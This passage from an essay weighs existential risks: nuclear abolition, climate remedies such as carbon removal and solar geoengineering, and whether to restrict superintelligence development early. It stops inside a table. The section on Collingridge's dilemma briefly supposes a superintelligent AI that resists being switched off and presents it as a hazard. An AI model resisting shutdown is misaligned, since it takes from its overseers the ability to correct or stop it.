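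The starting figure of 1 per cent a year is also a guess. At that rate, the chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war would be about 45 per cent, so the record of some eighty years without one is only weak evidence that the figure is too high. It is much better evidence against very high estimates, since at 5 per cent a year the chance would be under 2 per cent. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the cumulative risk somewhat. If the true figure were equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, the chance of a nuclear war within 50 years would be 33 per cent instead of 39.

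The calculation also shows that, over 50 years, removing nuclear weapons after ten years is safer than immediately halving the risk only if the yearly chance of nuclear war after removal is below about 0.37 per cent. Much of the argument about abolition is in effect about whether the risk would be that low.

### The case for abolition

The case rests on five claims:

- As long as the arsenals exist, governments cannot bring the yearly chance of nuclear war close to zero.
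- Such a war could bring down civilisation.
- A world without nuclear weapons would be safer even if other wars became more likely.
- Governments could get to zero without making war more likely on the way.
- Once disarmed, they could stay disarmed.

The history of false alarms and the results of war games both support the claim that some risk will always remain. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* cites a series of war games in which teams played out a war over Taiwan 15 times. Three of the games ended in an all-out nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. This suggests that leaders who want to avoid such a war could still end up in one, although the games are not a forecast, because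 the players risk nothing.

Whether a nuclear war could bring down civilisation depends largely on how severe the nuclear winter would be. If the models that predict a milder winter are right, abolition would still save a great many lives, but the existential argument for it would be much weaker.

#### Does deterrence keep the peace?

Defenders of nuclear weapons object that abolition would bring back great-power war. Two world wars broke out within 25 years of each other, but there has been none since 1945. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons explain this, because no leader can hope to gain from a war that would destroy his own country. John Mueller replied in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and the victors' broad satisfaction with its results would have been enough to prevent another world war.

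Recent wars support both sides. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent an attack. But both countries then took care to avoid escalation, as SIPRI acknowledges, and fear of nuclear war was very likely one reason. Many Ukrainians regret that their country gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s, although Moscow had always controlled the launch codes.

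Deterrence has probably made leaders more cautious, but that isn't enough to justify it, because the wars it prevents have to be weighed against the risk of nuclear war. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people. If abolition raised the annual chance of a war on that scale by one percentage point, which would be a large increase, it would add 700,000 expected deaths a year. A nuclear war that killed 2 billion people would account for as many expected deaths if its annual chance were 0.035 per cent. A defender of deterrence therefore has to believe that it almost never fails, or that a big conventional war in a disarmed world would soon turn nuclear.

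#### Small arsenals and Schelling's nervous world

The economist Thomas Schelling believed that nuclear danger would persist after disarmament. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he described "a nervous world" in which a dozen countries had plans to rebuild their bombs at short notice and to attack each other's nuclear plants first. Any crisis could set off a race to rearm, and the first country to finish could dictate terms or strike.

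He had worried about small arsenals since the early 1960s. If a surprise attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, a country with ten warheads has a 35 per cent chance of losing them all, while a country with 100 has a chance of about 3 in 100,000. A country with few warheads therefore has more reason to fear a first strike, and its rival has more reason to try one. In November Trump told Fox News, "You only need about ten", though he added that deep cuts would be hard for him. Ten might be enough on submarines that nobody could find, but not in known silos.

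Governments might eliminate the existential danger well before they abolished nuclear weapons, although very small arsenals would make the balance between them less stable. If each of the nine nuclear-armed countries had ten warheads, the world would have 90. Xia and colleagues estimated that a war with 100 bombs of the size used on Hiroshima could cause about 255 million people to starve. That would be a horrifying catastrophe, but it would probably not end civilisation.

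A similar reply applies to Schelling's disarmed world. A race to rebuild would take weeks or months, giving other governments a chance to notice and negotiate, and any war that followed would involve a handful of bombs. Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild could itself deter, since a country that cheated would know that its victims could soon have bombs too. I don't think anyone can settle this dispute in advance.

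#### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons could be lost, although critics of abolition often say that the weapons cannot be uninvented. They interviewed American weapons designers and argued that much of the craft is tacit, so people learn it by working beside someone who has it and cannot fully write it down. In their view, if a generation passed without anyone designing a bomb, that knowledge would die out, and a later government would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it. Britain and the Soviet Union both needed years to build their first bombs, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American design.

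The comparison is less clear than it looks, because both countries spent much of that time producing plutonium. A later episode supports MacKenzie and Spinardi better. When the United States set out to refurbish an old warhead in the 2000s, it found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had retired. Recovering the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

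Simple bombs depend less on experienced designers. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb from public information. After about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. Losing skills can therefore slow the rebuilding of a modern arsenal, but would probably not stop a determined government from making a crude bomb. That government would lack plutonium or enriched uranium, however, so a disarmed world would depend more on controlling these materials than on the loss of skills.

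#### What relations would abolition need?

None of these replies helps much if the great powers are preparing to fight each other. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Rhys Lewis-Jones distinguishes security *against* a rival, which is how NATO and its opponents now think, from security *with* a rival, or "common security". Abolition needs something like common security, because each government has to believe that its own survival depends on its rival feeling safe. He adds that nuclear weapons have become part of how some states see themselves, so disarming can feel like a loss of identity even where it would make the country safer.

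In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones doubts that a gradual campaign to devalue nuclear weapons can succeed while deterrence remains in place. He would like a supranational body, probably the UN Security Council, to take control of them, but admits that the chances are marginal. They may be even lower, since the Council's five permanent members are all nuclear powers with vetoes. A body that held the last warheads would also be dangerous if anyone captured it.

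His point about relations between the great powers is stronger than his proposal for an institution. The history of the arsenals suggests that governments can begin to disarm while they still fear each other, and that trust and disarmament can then grow together, so his point is less circular than it may sound. Reagan and Gorbachev were still rivals when they agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and the inspections that followed gave each side evidence that the other was keeping its word. Most of the fall from 70,000 warheads came in the two decades after the agreement, when relations were at their best.

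## Climate policy, where the danger exists and is still growing

The stock of greenhouse gas in the air grows every day as a side effect of driving, heating homes and making cement, whereas a nuclear arsenal grows only if a government decides to build more warheads.

Oceans and plants absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit each year. Because so much of the rest lasts for centuries, peak warming depends mostly on the total emitted over time and very little on when it was emitted. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates about 0.1 °C of warming for every 200 billion tonnes, or five years of emissions at the current rate, according to its summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). A large coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year for 40 years therefore adds about 0.0001 °C. Closing it after 20 years prevents half of that warming but does not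 undo the half caused by carbon dioxide it has already emitted.

If the whole world stopped adding carbon dioxide, warming would roughly stop too. It would not reverse for a very long time, because two slow processes nearly cancel out: the oceans would keep absorbing the gas, which cools the planet, while still warming up in response to what remained. Climate policy therefore needs remedial measures for the gas already in the air as well as preventive ones for new emissions. (Methane is a partial exception. It breaks down in about a decade, so if people emit less of it, the existing stock shrinks by itself.)

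### What each measure acts on

People can act on the cause (emissions), on the danger (excess greenhouse gas in the air) or on the harm (floods, failed harvests and deaths from heat).

| Measure | Cause | Danger | Harm | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts | Reduce it | Slow its growth, and stop it at net zero | Less in future | Preventive for new gas |
| Carbon removal | No direct effect | Shrinks it | Less in future, but past losses remain | Remedial: eliminating if it took out all the excess, otherwise mitigating |
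| Solar geoengineering | No direct effect | Leaves the gas but hides some of its warming | Less from heat, none avoided from ocean acidity | Remedial, mitigating |
| Adaptation | No direct effect | No effect | Less from the same warming | Remedial, mitigating |
| Compensation for loss and damage | No direct effect | No effect | Pays for some of it afterwards | Neither |

Compensation falls outside both kinds because it deals with harm that has already happened. It could prevent further harm if governments cut emissions to avoid paying it, but the sums paid to date are far too small to have that effect.

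People sometimes confuse carbon capture with carbon removal. Trapping carbon dioxide at a power station's chimney cuts emissions by keeping new gas out of the air. Carbon removal takes out gas that is already there, for example by growing forests or by filtering air and storing the carbon dioxide underground.

### Cuts promised and cuts needed

The planet is now about 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialisation. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. UNEP's latest projections of warming by 2100 are 2.8 °C under current policies, 2.6 °C if countries carry out their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and 2.1 °C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

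Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, but a drop in land-use emissions, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset the increase. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

UNEP measures the "emissions gap" between what countries have pledged and what a temperature goal requires. To follow the lowest remaining path back to 1.5 °C, the world would have to emit 45 per cent less in 2035 than in 2025. The new pledges, fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent. That leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035 for 1.5 °C, or 6 billion for staying below 2 °C. Closing the 1.5 °C gap would take cuts averaging 5.7 per cent a year for ten years, slightly more than the fall in fossil carbon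 dioxide emissions during the first year of the Covid pandemic.

The pledges have made some difference. *COP31 Outcomes* (2026), from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, says the world was heading for about 4 °C of warming before the Paris Agreement, which is worse than today's outlook. Some of the improvement must be due to cheaper solar panels, and the agreement only partly explains their fall in price. The outlook got worse this year, partly because the United States has left the agreement, as UNEP's Anne Olhoff explains in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

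Governments failed to agree on an overall declaration at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November. The final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C and mentioned carbon capture but not fossil fuels. Opponents feared that the wording on capture could justify continued fossil fuel production, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and point out that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance.

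The conference still reached 36 narrower decisions. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries set a goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. Meeting this goal would help prevent climate change only to the extent that the electricity comes from clean sources.

### Passing 1.5 °C and coming back

UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid exceeding the 1.5 °C limit by more than 0.1 °C. It now hopes the overshoot will be temporary, with warming peaking around the middle of the century and returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. In the lowest such path, warming has a 66 per cent chance of peaking no higher than 1.7 to 1.8 °C, and about a 50 per cent chance of being back at 1.5 °C by 2100. If the peak is above 1.8 °C, returning this century "becomes increasingly challenging", according to Eos' *The world will overshoot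 1.5°C and must now remove carbon*.

Bringing the temperature back down would require steep emission cuts, followed by removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At UNEP's ratio, that removal would lower the temperature by about 0.16 °C. The two temperatures have different probabilities, so they cannot simply be subtracted, even though doing so suggests a larger drop.

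Removing 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 would take an average of a little over 4 billion tonnes a year. People now remove about 2 billion a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests, which can burn. According to the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, newer methods that store carbon more durably removed only about 1.3 million tonnes a year. They would have to grow about a thousandfold to supply even a third of the 4 billion needed. At an optimistic $100 a tonne, removing all 320 billion tonnes would cost $32 trillion. UNEP itself calls removal on this scale uncertain.

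Even then, removal would only reduce the danger. People have emitted roughly 2,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, about eight times as much as the plan would remove.

Many of the harms would also outlast the overshoot. Debra Roberts, who co-wrote UNEP's report on overshoot, says in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* that going back to 1.5 °C "doesn't mean we return to the same world we left". Extinct species do not come back, ice sheets melt much faster than they regrow, and thawed permafrost releases carbon that people would also have to remove. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner et al., 2024) estimated that each century above 1.5 °C would add about 40 centimetres to sea level by 2300, whether or not temperatures later fell. Low-lying islands are in danger sooner, because another 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050 could double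 flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific, according to the Health Policy Watch article.

The order in which people act therefore matters more than a simple carbon account shows. A tonne emitted now and removed in 2080 cancels out in the account, but it warms the planet for more than fifty years.

### Cooling the planet without removing the gas

Solar geoengineering would lower temperatures by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would spray sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, where they form tiny reflective droplets. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines showed that the basic mechanism works when it cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

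The method would work quickly and cost very little by the standards of climate policy. But it would not remove any carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. It could also change rainfall, helping some countries and hurting others.

The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped suddenly, most of the warming the droplets had offset would return within a decade or two, an effect called termination shock. If the droplets were offsetting 1 °C of warming and most of it came back in ten years, the planet would warm three or four times as fast as it does today. In 2018, Trisos and colleagues modelled a sudden stop and looked at how quickly plants and animals would have to move to stay in a climate they could tolerate. In the places richest in species, they would have to move more than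 twice as fast as under ordinary climate change.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, think people worry too much about the rapid warming that could follow if solar geoengineering stopped suddenly. An interruption would have to last for months before temperatures rose much, several countries could keep spare aircraft, and any government facing such warming would have a strong reason to restart the programme. A planned exit could be spread over decades and cause no shock.

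This is a good answer to a budget dispute or an attack on one airbase, but a much weaker one if the governments have collapsed. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra described that case in *Double catastrophe* (2013). A nuclear war or a terrible pandemic ends the geoengineering flights, and the survivors then face rapid warming just when they are least able to cope with it. Even if solar geoengineering never threatened humanity by itself, it could prevent people from recovering from a catastrophe that they would otherwise have recovered from.

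Stopping the cooling flights safely also depends on carbon removal. If the flights were masking 0.5 °C of warming, people would have to remove about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, by UNEP's ratio, to keep that warming from returning. This is three times what the overshoot plan requires. Otherwise they would have to continue the flights for centuries, or let the warming return slowly and adapt to it.

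### Does the promise of a remedy weaken support for cuts?

Critics of carbon removal and geoengineering fear that people will put less effort into prevention if they think a remedy is coming. Researchers call this moral hazard, by analogy with the insured driver who takes less care. They have tested for it in ordinary people several times, with mixed results.

Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults different texts about carbon removal, or none. Those who read about removal in general, filtering carbon from the air, or burning plants for energy and storing the carbon found climate change less threatening, which in turn made them less willing to support emission cuts. This indirect effect was stronger among conservatives, though in some groups the texts partly offset it by also raising support in other ways. Reading about reforestation had no such effect, and made conservatives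 somewhat more supportive of cuts.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found the reverse for solar geoengineering. They told some of a group of more than 650 Germans about spraying particles into the stratosphere, then let everyone in the group spend real money on carbon offsets. Those who had been told bought more offsets than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them. In the largest test, Merk and Wagner (2024) showed Facebook advertisements to about 340,000 people and measured whether mentioning removal or geoengineering changed their willingness to support an environmental group's work on cutting emissions. Mentioning them made little or no difference. Clicking on an advertisement requires no sacrifice, so this is weak evidence about what people would give up, but a large effect would probably have shown.

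Ministers and companies make most of the decisions, so the public may be the wrong group to test for moral hazard. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups play a game in which one "policymaker" could use geoengineering and the "citizens" decided how much to contribute to other measures. The citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers had expected them to contribute less, so they often refused to use it even when it would have left everyone better off.

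Modellers have found larger effects, though they measured something different, the extra warming that results if planners count on a remedy that never arrives. Realmonte and colleagues (2019) modelled plans that relied on machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air, then removed the machines. Warming overshot the target by up to 0.8 °C. McLaren (2020) added up several ways in which promised removals might replace emissions cuts or fail to appear, and got as much as 1.4 °C of extra warming. Because this total combines pessimistic assumptions, it is not a forecast.

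Climate planners have relied on carbon removal. Fuss and colleagues found in 2014 that, of the 116 scenarios gathered by the IPCC with a good chance of keeping warming below 2 °C, 101 used bioenergy with carbon capture and storage to remove carbon dioxide from the air, although almost no facilities for this existed then. It is much harder to tell whether governments would have cut emissions faster without those scenarios, because they had many other reasons to delay. The evidence gives little reason to keep the public from hearing about removal or geoengineering, but it does support setting separate targets for emissions cuts and removals, so that governments cannot use a promise to remove carbon in 2070 to justify keeping open a power station that should close in 2030.

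### Living with the warming that remains

Adaptation works, but few of the people who need it can afford it. UNEP estimates that developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035 for measures such as sea walls, hardier crops and warning systems. Public money from richer countries came to between $28.2 and $31.7 billion in 2024, about a tenth of the estimated need, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). More than half of the finance was loans.

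In 2025 governments agreed to triple adaptation finance by 2035, which would cover 20 to 29 per cent of the need, but at Antalya they could not agree on which figure to triple. Developing countries also spend about $50 billion a year of their own money on adaptation. Even with this spending and the tripling, more than half of the need would remain unmet in 2035, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered*. Some of the money does little for adaptation. Of 111 investments that UNEP examined, only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale, and 21 had no direct adaptation focus.

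Adaptation also has limits. Walls will not save coral reefs, and some islands will become unlivable whatever their governments build. Countries set up a loss and damage fund for such losses. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the fund received 176 requests from 119 countries in its first round, for a total of about $2.8 billion. It had $342 million to give out, about 12 per cent of the amount requested.

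### The duty to prevent and the duty to repair

Contributions to the loss and damage fund are voluntary, and when governments adopted the Paris Agreement they recorded that its article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability. The International Court of Justice addressed liability separately in its advisory opinion of July 2025, which called climate change an "urgent and existential threat". At the UN General Assembly's request, the court set out what states must do to protect the climate and what legal consequences they face if they fail and cause significant harm.

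The court's first answer is that a state has a duty to use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its control from seriously damaging the climate. The duty requires a proper effort, judged by a strict standard, but does not require the state to guarantee results. It also covers the activities of private companies, so a government can breach it by failing to regulate them. The court mentioned fossil fuel exploration licences and fossil fuel subsidies as possible breaches.

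Under the second answer, a state that has broken its duty must stop the breach. It must also make full reparation if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. Reparation can mean paying compensation, making a formal apology, or restoring what the breach damaged, for instance by rebuilding infrastructure or reviving an ecosystem.

Every state always has a duty to prevent harm, but it owes reparation only after a breach. The court held that the wrongful act is the breach, not the emissions themselves, so a state that did everything it reasonably could would owe nothing for the damage its remaining emissions caused. A state that breaches the duty must still comply with it, even after paying compensation.

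The court's opinion is not itself binding, but it describes legal duties that are. Proving causation may be the harder obstacle. An island state would have to link a particular flood to one country's failure to regulate emissions, when nearly two hundred countries have added greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. The court thought this difficult but not impossible.

### Are climate remedies palliative?

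Some scholars think that societies choose weak remedies because of what they are trying to protect. Simon Dalby argued in *Security and Environmental Change* (2009) that rich countries try to secure a way of life that runs on fossil fuels, the source of the danger. Matt McDonald similarly argues in *Ecological Security* (2021) that governments that treat climate change as a threat to the nation tend to prepare for symptoms such as conflict and migration. Measures that fit this outlook, such as higher walls, stronger borders and perhaps sulphur in the stratosphere, ease the symptoms without addressing the cause.

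The failed Antalya text, which mentioned carbon capture but not fossil fuels, fits this description. So does UNEP's overshoot report as described in Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), which criticises the report for saying little about phasing out fossil fuels.

The argument is persuasive as a description of politics but a poor guide to individual measures. Building a cyclone shelter in a Bangladeshi village does not defend anyone's right to burn coal. People need palliative measures against the warming they can no longer avoid, because removing its cause will take decades. A measure can also protect a way of life while removing the cause, as when a family switches to an electric car and a heat pump and lives much as it did before. The argument is more convincing for flying or eating beef, which have no good substitutes yet.

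### The ozone layer, where governments acted early

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a measure that dealt with the cause of a threat while preserving a way of life. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to halve CFC production, and by 1996 the rich countries had almost entirely stopped it without people having to give up their refrigerators.

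Like carbon dioxide, CFCs last for decades in the air, so by 1987 a danger already existed and every further tonne added to it. The Montreal Protocol was preventive in the same sense as a cut in carbon dioxide emissions, but it came while the amount of CFCs in the air was still small.

Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. Compared with 1980, that world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled in the northern summer. Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that unregulated CFCs would also have caused about 2.5 °C of warming by the end of this century, on top of the warming from carbon dioxide. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and the extra ultraviolet light would have stunted the plants that absorb carbon.

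These are worst-case estimates. They assume that governments would have let two-thirds of the ozone disappear without acting, when they would surely have done something sooner. An estimate for a nearer date depends less on that assumption, and Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) calculated that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013 without the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol led manufacturers to replace CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to phase those down as well.

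Early action was only one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. People also did not have to remove the CFCs already released, and the protocol did not even require anyone to collect those left in old refrigerators. The CFCs in the air are slowly breaking down, and in 2022 the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP expected the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066. Carbon dioxide does not break down in the air this way, so a climate treaty as strict as the Montreal Protocol would stop the danger from growing but still leave most of the existing gas for people to remove or live with.

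## Whether to act before the danger is certain

The ozone hole was strong evidence of danger, found early enough to act on, and governments restricted CFCs two years after scientists reported it. Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence development doubt they can count on a similar warning, so they want governments to act while experts still disagree about whether the danger will ever arise.

### The case for acting early

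Their argument has three premises:

1. The catastrophe would leave nobody to try again.
2. The danger would be harder to remove once it existed than to avoid.
3. Governments could lift a restriction that turned out to be a mistake.

If all three are true, restricting too early wastes some years of progress, while restricting too late may cost everything.

A threat of extinction that people fear may turn out not to be real. In 1945, some people feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be impossible. A government that restricted every technology somebody feared would restrict a great many harmless ones. This is a reason to require some evidence of danger, but not certainty. If a restriction did as much harm as a million deaths and was sure to work, it would be worthwhile against any danger with more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people.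 If it had only a 1 in 10 chance of working, the danger would have to be more likely than 1 in 800. The median AI researcher's estimate of the danger from AI, 5 per cent, is well above both figures, though halting AI development might do far more harm than a million deaths.

The history of nuclear arsenals supports the second premise. But people who act early may restrict the wrong thing. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of sonic booms. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it also banned any quieter supersonic plane designed later. A ban on large training runs could fail in a worse way, because it could miss a dangerous system that needed little training, and governments might already have stopped looking for one.

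Some precautionary restrictions are relaxed within a few years, while others last for decades. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules the next year. American authorities relaxed those rules within a few years, after the feared accidents did not happen. The American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted more than fifty years, until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. One likely reason for the difference is that the biologists who paused were eager to resume their work, whereas hardly anyone had a supersonic airliner to fly.

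A strict international halt to AI development might continue after the reasons for it had gone, even if AI companies were eager to resume. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how this could happen without anyone choosing a permanent ban. Whenever the restart date arrived, the people in charge, mostly neither very old nor very ill, might prefer to wait a little longer, and so might their successors. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but not if one international body had wide discretion over the timing. A pause by the leading company alone carries less of this risk because it would end once a competitor caught up, but he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead.

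### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology early on, but know too little about its harms at that stage to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A government in 1900, for example, could easily have restricted cars but could not have foreseen smog. By the time the smog came, people had built whole cities around driving.

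Governments now face the same problem with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge's dilemma is less severe in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, looks separately at what people know about a risk and how well they can control it. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new engine gives off pollutants that chemists already understand, so regulators need not wait decades to learn what to measure. People know less about the risks of nuclear power, because the worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but they can control those risks well because there are few plants, experts run them,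 and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

The article supports this by comparing deaths from nuclear power and coal. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people at the time, and its radiation may cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal plants caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone, more than the estimated toll of three Chernobyl accidents.

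According to the article, the hardest cases involve new ways of causing harm, harm that depends on how people respond, or broad and ill-defined capabilities. Superintelligence seems to fit all three descriptions. For now, control is fairly good because training the largest models takes enormous data centres, so there is reason to act before training gets cheaper.

Much of the past success also depended on regulators having time to catch up. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up later, which worked because the damage built up slowly and was partly reversible. Early uncertainty also biases decisions. The ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters found that when nobody knows how many fish can safely be taken from a fishery, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and people catch too many.

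Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, such as keeping other options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and making systems less sensitive to error. On this advice, developers should keep a model on their own servers, where they can still withdraw it. A superintelligent system that could resist being switched off would be extremely hard to correct. His approach therefore gives some support to a halt, although he was writing about power stations and cars.

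### Why early treaties are weak and late ones change little

Deciding when to act is harder still when states have to agree. In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) argues that early agreements are held back because states do not yet know what the technology will do, and so cannot tell what they would gain from a treaty, and because the few states that have most of the technology resist rules that the others want. Both obstacles shrink as knowledge spreads and other countries catch up. By then, though, industries, armies and government agencies have grown up around the technology, and the weak early rules have become the starting point for later ones, which are more binding but differ little in content.

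Rabitz uses synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, to illustrate the early stage. The World Health Organization has issued voluntary guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed the field without agreeing on specific rules. The late-stage example is nuclear power. Within a year of Chernobyl, governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting accidents and one on helping afterwards. A broader safety convention followed in 1994. These agreements mostly turned existing voluntary standards into law, and inspection remained weak.

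The claim that states would have agreed on better rules at a different time is hard to test, and two cases are not enough to do it. The Montreal Protocol also departs from the pattern, since governments repeatedly tightened and widened it. Rabitz allows for such variation, and lock-in was mild in this case because CFCs had substitutes.

The theory suggests that a strong AI treaty is unlikely soon, because uncertainty is high and a few countries have most of the capacity. But that concentration could also help. If the United States and China agreed on a halt, they would have far more power to enforce it than two average countries, and they would need fewer partners. The theory also implies that the best time to negotiate is after states understand the danger but before too many people depend on the technology. Such a period may not exist, and if it does, fast progress in AI would shorten it.

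### How the bomb became entrenched

Rendall (2026) recounts in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* that when the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity at all, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced enough to give it up. By the time most people recognised the threat, armies and alliances relied on the bomb, which made it harder to give up.

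Rendall adds a second reason, which would apply even to leaders who fully understood the danger. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. In an earlier article, *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, he calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", because the people alive now get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the expected harm. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year. Over 25 years, one generation faces a risk of about 2.5 per cent, which it might accept in return for peace. If forty generations in a row accept the same risk, the combined risk is 63 per cent.

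Each generation has the same reason to leave the problem to the next, but surveys suggest that people do not consciously reason this way. Many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, but they see it as distant and believe they can do nothing about it.

Rendall thinks deterrence is bound to fail eventually. This follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however low, but not if governments keep reducing it. Nuclear weapons are not completely entrenched either, since South Africa gave up its bombs and the superpowers scrapped most of theirs. But the superpowers kept enough for deterrence, which is the benefit Rendall would expect them to protect.

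He expects solar geoengineering, and possibly AI, to follow the same pattern. Each new AI model benefits its makers and users immediately, while the chance that it is the dangerous one may look small. If so, the second premise is stronger than it first appears, because a danger can become hard to remove when people profit from it, even if removing it would be technically simple.

### What waiting is worth

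Whether to delay a technology depends largely on what people would learn in the meantime. Suppose a technology is worth 1 if it is safe and −5 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10 per cent. Never building it is worth 0. Building it now is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so a government that had to decide today would build it.

Now suppose the government can wait for one period, which makes everything that follows worth 5 per cent less. If the government learns during the wait whether the technology is safe, it builds only if the technology is safe, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If it learns nothing, it builds anyway, one period late, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

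Waiting therefore risks a loss of 0.02 for a possible gain of 0.455. Waiting is better than building now if it has more than about a 4 per cent chance of revealing the answer. Even a wait of 15 periods would be better if the answer were certain to come at the end.

The test does not have to be perfect either. If it caught 80 per cent of dangerous technologies and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of safe ones, waiting one period for it would still be worth about 0.67. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974 that if people cannot undo a decision, the chance to learn more is a reason to put it off.

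A loss of 5 is also mild for an existential threat. If it were above 9, building now would be worth less than never building, so nothing would be lost by waiting, even if it brought no new information.

This changes if a rival may build the technology during the wait without checking whether it is dangerous. A dangerous technology harms everyone, no matter who builds it, but the benefit of a safe one may go to the rival alone or be shared by everyone. The table gives the value of a wait that would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, compared with a value of 0.4 for building first.

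| Chance that a rival builds during the wait | Rival keeps the benefit | Everyone shares the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
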